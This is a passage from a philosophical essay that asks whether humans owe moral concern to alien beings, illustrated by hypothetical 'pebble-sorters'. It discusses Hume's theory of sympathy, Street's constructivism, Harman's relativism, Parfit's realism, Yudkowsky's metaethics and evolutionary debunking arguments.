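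Researchers could also measure moral weight by gradually increasing the pebble-sorter's pain until the participant switched to treating the pebble-sorter. Repeating the choice with a pebble-sorter as the doctor would help distinguish participants who think every species may favour its own from those who think humans are worth more.

Researchers could apply the same method to Schubert and colleagues' question by adding a future in which humans die out and equally happy aliens replace them. The aliens would have human-like aims, such as friendship and music, in one version and value only heaps of pebbles in the other. If people minded extinction much less in the first version, that would suggest they care about the survival of human values as well as human beings.

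## Whether moral concern depends on human values

Even if humans made morality, it doesn't follow that aliens have no place in it. Surveys and experiments can only record what humans care about, and some people think morality is nothing more than that. A few of them exclude aliens, reasoning that morality is about humans because humans made it.

### Source and scope

Williams (1995), in *Must a concern for the environment be centred on human beings?*, distinguishes whose questions we are asking from whose interests the answers refer to, two matters that this reasoning conflates. Questions about conservation, his topic, are human questions because only humans, at least on this planet, can discuss conservation and adopt policies about it. He adds that the answers must rest on values that humans can make part of their lives. But few people who care about conservation think the policies should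 benefit only humans.

Moral concern can have a human source without being limited to humans in scope. Grau remarks that it isn't surprising if an ethics that comes from us is largely about us, but that it doesn't have to be. O'Neill (1997), in *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism*, likewise holds that all ethical reasoning centres on humans in one sense, because it addresses agents, but that its starting points differ in how much they favour the human species.

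The inference from "our morality is human" to "only humans count" needs another premise, such as that people only ever care about their own experiences. On this theory, a doctor who wants to end a pebble-sorter's pain really wants to stop feeling upset about it. Williams rejects a similar theory about damaged landscapes. He says that a guarantee that nobody would ever learn of the damage would not cheer anyone up, and that it would be no improvement if people simply stopped caring. Similarly, the doctor would refuse a pill that made her forget her patient, because she wants the patient to get better.

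A second candidate does make the inference valid:

1. Things matter only because humans, after careful reflection, would care about them.
2. After careful reflection, humans would care only about humans.
3. Therefore only humans matter.

The second step is a prediction about human psychology, and there is a good deal of evidence against it. Edwin Pister, a California fisheries biologist, worked for years to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish that nobody could eat or catch for sport. Callicott reports in *Intrinsic Value in Nature* that Pister and his allies took the case to the United States Supreme Court and won. When people asked Pister what good the fish was, he eventually learned to answer, "What good are you?" Someone could still predict that Pister would have lost interest in the fish after more reflection, but they would need a reason to think so.

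The last candidate premise is that a morality can protect only those who share it or helped make it. Some versions of the community view include this premise, and Korsgaard rejects it in her argument about lawmakers. The fact that humans made morality does not justify the premise, which is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

Callicott shows how value can come from humans and still extend to other things. He thinks that nothing would be valuable if nobody valued anything, and that "value" is a verb before it is a noun. But people can value a thing for its own sake as well as for its usefulness, as Pister valued the fish. Benzoni calls this position anthropogenic, meaning that humans generate value, but not anthropocentric. He sides instead with Holmes Rolston, an environmental philosopher who considers it mistaken and arrogant to suppose humans are the source of value. The charge of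 arrogance has less force for suffering, because a pebble-sorter in pain is itself a subject that values things, and it would still mind a burn if every human disappeared.

Even if some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, one of them might be that humans come first. Grau answered Savulescu's charge about reasons in this way. The humanists whom Williams criticised thought that the universe itself ranked humans high.

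### If suffering gives everyone a reason

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone values. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the nature of agony gives people a reason to avoid it. If all reasons came from desires, he pointed out, someone who did not care about his own future agony might have no reason to avoid it, which Parfit found incredible. He also thought suffering was bad both for the person who suffers and impersonally. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend a related view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

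On this kind of realism, humans have a reason to relieve a pebble-sorter's pain, and a pebble-sorter that finds a burning human has a reason to put out the fire, even if doing so builds no heaps. The pebble-sorter may still walk past, because a being can have a reason without noticing it or feeling moved by it. Humans would therefore be unwise to count on a clever alien's kindness, even if realism is true.

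A pebble-sorter could also be a realist and say that the correctness of a heap of 101 pebbles gives every rational being a reason to build one, though humans are too dull to see it. It would find this claim self-evident, as Sidgwick and Nagel found theirs. Realists about suffering can reply that every creature that feels pain has some experience of what makes pain bad, whereas only pebble-sorters see value in heaps.

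This difference is real, but it doesn't answer Carlson's objection to Nagel. The two species can agree that pain is bad for whichever of them feels it without agreeing that one's pain gives the other a reason to help. A pebble-sorter that cares only about heaps could accept everything humans tell it about pain and still see no reason to help them, because their pain seems irrelevant to sorting.

### How far sympathy reaches

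David Hume thought that morality comes from feeling. In his *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740*, he compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day located in the mind and not in objects. He wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean that your nature makes you feel blame when you think about it. Later in the letter, he wished he could avoid concluding that morality concerns only human nature and human life. He worried that if morality rests on sentiment, we cannot know whether superior beings share it. Even if morality expresses only human feelings, this leaves open whether those feelings may be about the suffering of other beings.

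Sympathy is the feeling that matters most. Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, compares people to strings wound equally tight, so that the motion of one passes to the rest. We infer another person's passion from its causes or effects rather than perceiving it directly, and our idea of it becomes so lively that we start to feel it ourselves. Hume says the sight of assistants laying out bandages and heating irons would fill him with pity and terror even before an operation began.

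A burnt pebble-sorter could set off this process in a human, because humans know how burns feel, but a scattered heap would not, because humans do not naturally associate scattered pebbles with despair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion*, Hume thought emotions pass more strongly between people the more they resemble each other. Humans would at first feel very little sympathy for a species that had no faces and whose screams sounded cheerful.

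Hume's theory also includes a way to correct for this partiality. He noticed that people feel more for their countrymen than for foreigners but admire the same qualities in China as in England. A man may love his diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without thinking the servant more praiseworthy. Hume explains that if everyone judged only from their own position, they would constantly contradict one another and could not hold a reasonable conversation. So they adopt "steady and general points of view", much as they allow for distance when they judge whether a face is beautiful. They judge a person's character by its effects on those who deal with that person, whether these are friends or strangers.

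Someone who judged a human doctor this way would consider her effect on all her patients, including the pebble-sorter. If she let it burn because she wouldn't spend a minute helping it, she would seem callous. Hume admits that our feelings often fail to follow our corrected opinions, so the observer might make this judgement even while feeling less for the pebble-sorter than for a human.

In Hume's examples, people correct for distance, but it isn't obvious that they can correct for strangeness in the same way. We can imagine standing next to Brutus, though it is harder to imagine being close to a creature whose mind works on different principles. Hume thinks people make these corrections because they have to talk to each other, and this reason covers pebble-sorters only if humans talk to them too. A Humean who wants to include a mute and distant species has to rely on the weaker reason that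 people who have learned to disregard distance, nationality and looks may feel uneasy about stopping at species, as many do. On Hume's theory, someone who felt no unease would be unusual but would not have missed any fact.

### Reasons that depend on who is asking

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, does not assume that human nature gives everyone roughly the same standard. Under the constructivism she set out in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's values together with the facts. Someone can be wrong about her reasons, because her values may have consequences she hasn't noticed, but no reasons exist independently of anyone's values.

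Street accepts that this has strange results. A perfectly consistent Caligula who valued only torturing people would have every reason to torture them. She also applies the theory to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. On one reading of the case, his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that the man's earlier and later stages would then effectively be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure the Tuesday one suffers. For a constructivist, there is no neutral standpoint from which to say that Monday's values are mistaken.

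A consistent pebble-sorter that valued only heaps of pebbles would have no reason to relieve a human's agony, unless the agony kept the human from carrying pebbles. Humans could be in the same position toward pebble-sorters. Korsgaard would disagree, since she thinks that pursuing any end commits an agent to the good of other creatures, but Street doubts that merely having values commits an agent to so much.

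None of this changes what humans have reason to do. If a woman values the relief of pain, whoever feels it, her own values give her a reason to help the pebble-sorter, even though it is indifferent to her. If she believes that hurting a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, her values already apply to pebble-sorters, whether or not she has thought about them. So even under constructivism, where Singer's arguments no longer reveal a truth that binds everyone, they can still show a person that her values apply to more beings than she realised.

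Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that morality depends on agreement, in the sense that people intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that others intend the same. Saying that someone morally ought to do something assumes that she shares the intentions that would give her a reason to do it. Harman imagined beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life. He thought it would be odd to say that it was wrong of them to attack us. We would regard them as terrible enemies and fight them, but we would not be accusing them of breaking a rule they had any reason to follow.

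On Harman's theory, humans could still wrong such beings, because people can make agreements about outsiders. Governments have agreed to limit the killing of whales, and they can criticise a government that breaks the agreement. Humans could likewise agree to spare pebble-sorters pain. But the theory implies that the strength of this protection depends on how much the parties care. Harman thought that agreements reflect the bargaining power of those who make them, and used this to explain why people accept a stronger duty not to harm others than to help them. The rich and strong gain from a ban on harm, but would bear most of the burden of a strict duty to help. Pebble-sorters outside the agreement have no bargaining power, so they would depend on human sympathy, like Hume's defenceless creatures.

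Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, from a series of posts in 2008, differs from both. He thinks the word "right" refers to a particular, very complicated standard, roughly what humans would value if they knew more and reflected on their values. The pebble-sorters' word for a correct heap refers to something else. When a human calls an act right and a pebble-sorter calls a heap correct, they aren't disagreeing, just as two people aren't disagreeing when one asks whether a number is even and the other asks whether it is prime. A pebble-sorter could work out what is right and have no interest in doing it.

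Yudkowsky's theory isn't relativism in the usual sense. If a pill made everyone enjoy murder, he would say murder was still wrong, because "wrong" refers to the standard people had before they took it. The theory also doesn't restrict concern to humans. If the standard includes ending pain wherever it occurs, then treating a pebble-sorter's burn is right, even though the pebble-sorter has no word for "right". When Soares and Yudkowsky express concern for alien minds, they are applying a human standard that extends beyond humans.

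### Whether evolution discredits partiality or sympathy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to argue against favouring one's own family and group. Parents who cared more for their own children than for others left more descendants, and groups whose members stood together probably did better than other groups. Evolution would therefore have made partiality feel right whether or not it is right. They argue that a belief in equal concern for strangers has no such explanation, since people who acted on it would have left fewer descendants. They think people reach this belief by reasoning, and that it remains credible when evolutionary explanations undermine competing beliefs.

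Even if the argument works, it only removes a piece of evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that human pain objectively counts for more than alien pain, and then notices that this feels obvious to her. If evolution was 90% likely to make it feel obvious whether or not it was true, the feeling isn't evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. To conclude that the two pains count equally, she needs an argument that doesn't depend on evolution.

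The same reasoning could also discredit sympathy. Humans respond to large eyes and high-pitched cries, very likely because their ancestors had to keep babies alive. Evolution also explains why creatures hate pain, since those indifferent to injury left few offspring. Guy Kahane argued in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that if evolutionary origins discredit partiality, they also discredit the conviction that suffering is bad. Any defense of that conviction may also work for partiality. A principle of weighing everyone's good equally is of little use once we no longer know what is good or bad for anyone.

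De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people know pain is bad from feeling it, not from instinct. Kammerer's doubts about introspection apply here. Even if the answer succeeds, someone with a toothache learns only that her own toothache is bad. Her belief that a pebble-sorter's toothache matters equally must come from something else. It may come from reason, or from sympathy that evolved for babies and companions and now extends to other creatures. If it comes from sympathy, equal concern is a by-product of evolution, and by-products are no more reliable guides to objective truth than adaptations are.

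Street aims the argument at realism as a whole. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she asks realists how evolution is connected to the objective values they believe in. If there is no connection, evolution could have given humans the right values only by an astonishing coincidence. If natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, realists need to explain why detecting them helped, when the simpler explanation is that certain attitudes led to more surviving children. She concludes that there were no independent truths for human values to match, but she doesn't conclude that people should give up their values.

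The argument can't easily discredit loyalty to humans without also discrediting sympathy. It threatens both attitudes if realists are its target, but neither for constructivists or followers of Hume, because on their views an attitude doesn't have to track anything. For example, parents still love their children after learning why evolution made them do so.

Evolutionary explanations can still play a more limited role by helping people correct particular moral reactions. Someone who already thinks that pain counts according to how bad it feels may notice that she pities furry aliens more than wormlike ones in equal pain. The explanation that pity evolved as a response to large-eyed babies accounts for this difference without suggesting that the wormlike aliens suffer less, so she has reason to discount it. But this correction depends on the standard she already had for whose pain counts.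 Someone whose standard puts humans first could use the same explanation to dismiss his pity for the aliens.

### Beings with no reason to care about us

If Street is right, a consistent pebble-sorter has no reason to care about human pain. Some people may feel that humans therefore need not care about its pain, on the principle that nobody owes concern to a being that has no reason to return it.

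Newborn babies are an obvious problem for the principle. A baby who will live for only a week never acquires a reason to care about anyone, yet almost everyone thinks that leaving it in avoidable pain would be terrible. Toads and mice have no reason to care about humans either, and people who think it wrong to torture a mouse don't base that judgment on what the mouse would do for them.

Someone could limit the principle to beings that can act on reasons. Babies and mice would then keep their protection, and only creatures like the pebble-sorters would lose it. But a burnt pebble-sorter would then have no claim to an anaesthetic while it was healthy, would gain one if the disease described earlier destroyed its ability to reason, and would lose that claim again if doctors cured it. It is hard to see why losing the ability to reason should strengthen a creature's claim to have its burn treated.

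A defender might compare a rational pebble-sorter to a neighbour who accepts help but never gives any. People resent that neighbour because he has a reason to help and ignores it. By hypothesis the pebble-sorter has no such reason, so in this respect it is like the mouse.

The principle has a stranger defect when both sides adopt it. Suppose humans have a reason to care about pebble-sorters only if pebble-sorters have a reason to care about humans, and vice versa. Then it is consistent for both species to have reasons and equally consistent for neither to, and the principle doesn't determine which is the case. One species must first get a reason from another source, and human sympathy would be enough to provide it.

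Williams says that HIV's interests make no claim on us, and that we do nothing wrong if we "take no prisoners". This does not support the principle, because he is arguing against people who think that things without experiences have interests, and a virus feels nothing. If viruses could feel agony, doctors would still have to destroy them to save their patients, but would have a reason to look for a painless way to do it.

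A pebble-sorter's indifference to human interests matters when humans have to rely on the pebble-sorter. It would be foolish to lend a quarry to a being that has no reason to give it back, or to let one with no concern for human life run a hospital. Agreements depend on what each side has reason to do, so the principle sounds sensible in a theory like Harman's. But relieving a being's suffering does not depend on its gratitude.

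### When two humans disagree

Suppose a doctor and her brother have all the relevant facts, and each has removed every inconsistency from their own values. She thinks a pebble-sorter's agony matters as much as a human's, while he thinks it doesn't matter at all.

Realists say that at least one of them is mistaken. If Parfit is right about suffering, the brother is mistaken. But Parfit also hoped that people who reasoned well under ideal conditions would agree, and he thought that deep disagreement under those conditions would count against his view. Once the doctor has found no error in her brother's reasoning, both of them ought to be somewhat less confident.

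A follower of Hume would first ask whether the brother has taken up the general point of view or is still judging from his own. If he has taken it up and feels nothing, the comparison with colours suggests treating him like someone who can't see red. Tomatoes are still red even though a few people are colour-blind, because the standard is how they look to people with normal vision. But if half of humanity shared the brother's reaction, there would be no normal reaction to use as a standard.

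On Street's view, the doctor has a reason to help the pebble-sorter and the brother has none. The doctor can't truthfully tell him that he is overlooking a reason, but she may have a reason to stop him if he tries to take the anaesthetic away. Few real people are like the brother. Most of their values are vague and some conflict, so someone who says that alien pain is nothing to him may well find, when asked whether a dog's pain matters, that he doesn't believe it.

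According to Harman, whether the doctor can say that her brother ought to treat the pebble-sorter depends on what the two have agreed to. If they both work at a hospital and intend to keep its rule of treating every patient, she can say it, whatever he feels about the pebble-sorter. If they share no such understanding, she can't, though she can still think badly of him and campaign for a new rule.

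Yudkowsky's theory faces the most awkward version of the case, because it assumes that humans who reflected carefully would end up with values similar enough for "right" to name one standard. Carlsmith calls robust agreement like this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He sees no proof that sharing genes, brains and much of their upbringing is enough to make humans agree. He gives the example of classical and negative utilitarians, who often think alike and read the same blogs, but if they had the power, the classical utilitarians would seek bliss and the negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

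Carlsmith also quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco Bay, which share several stops before one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral theories probably largely agree about accepting a headache to end an alien's agony, as in variant A, since so many of them support relieving agony when the sacrifice is small. They are much more likely to diverge on variant C.

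If the considered values of the doctor and her brother really do differ, Yudkowsky could say that "right" covers only what those values have in common. The pebble-sorter's pain would then fall outside it, and the doctor's concern would be an extra commitment of her own. Or he could say that the doctor and her brother each use "right" for a different standard. They would then no longer disagree about what is right, and the brother would differ from his sister much as a pebble-sorter differs from both of them.
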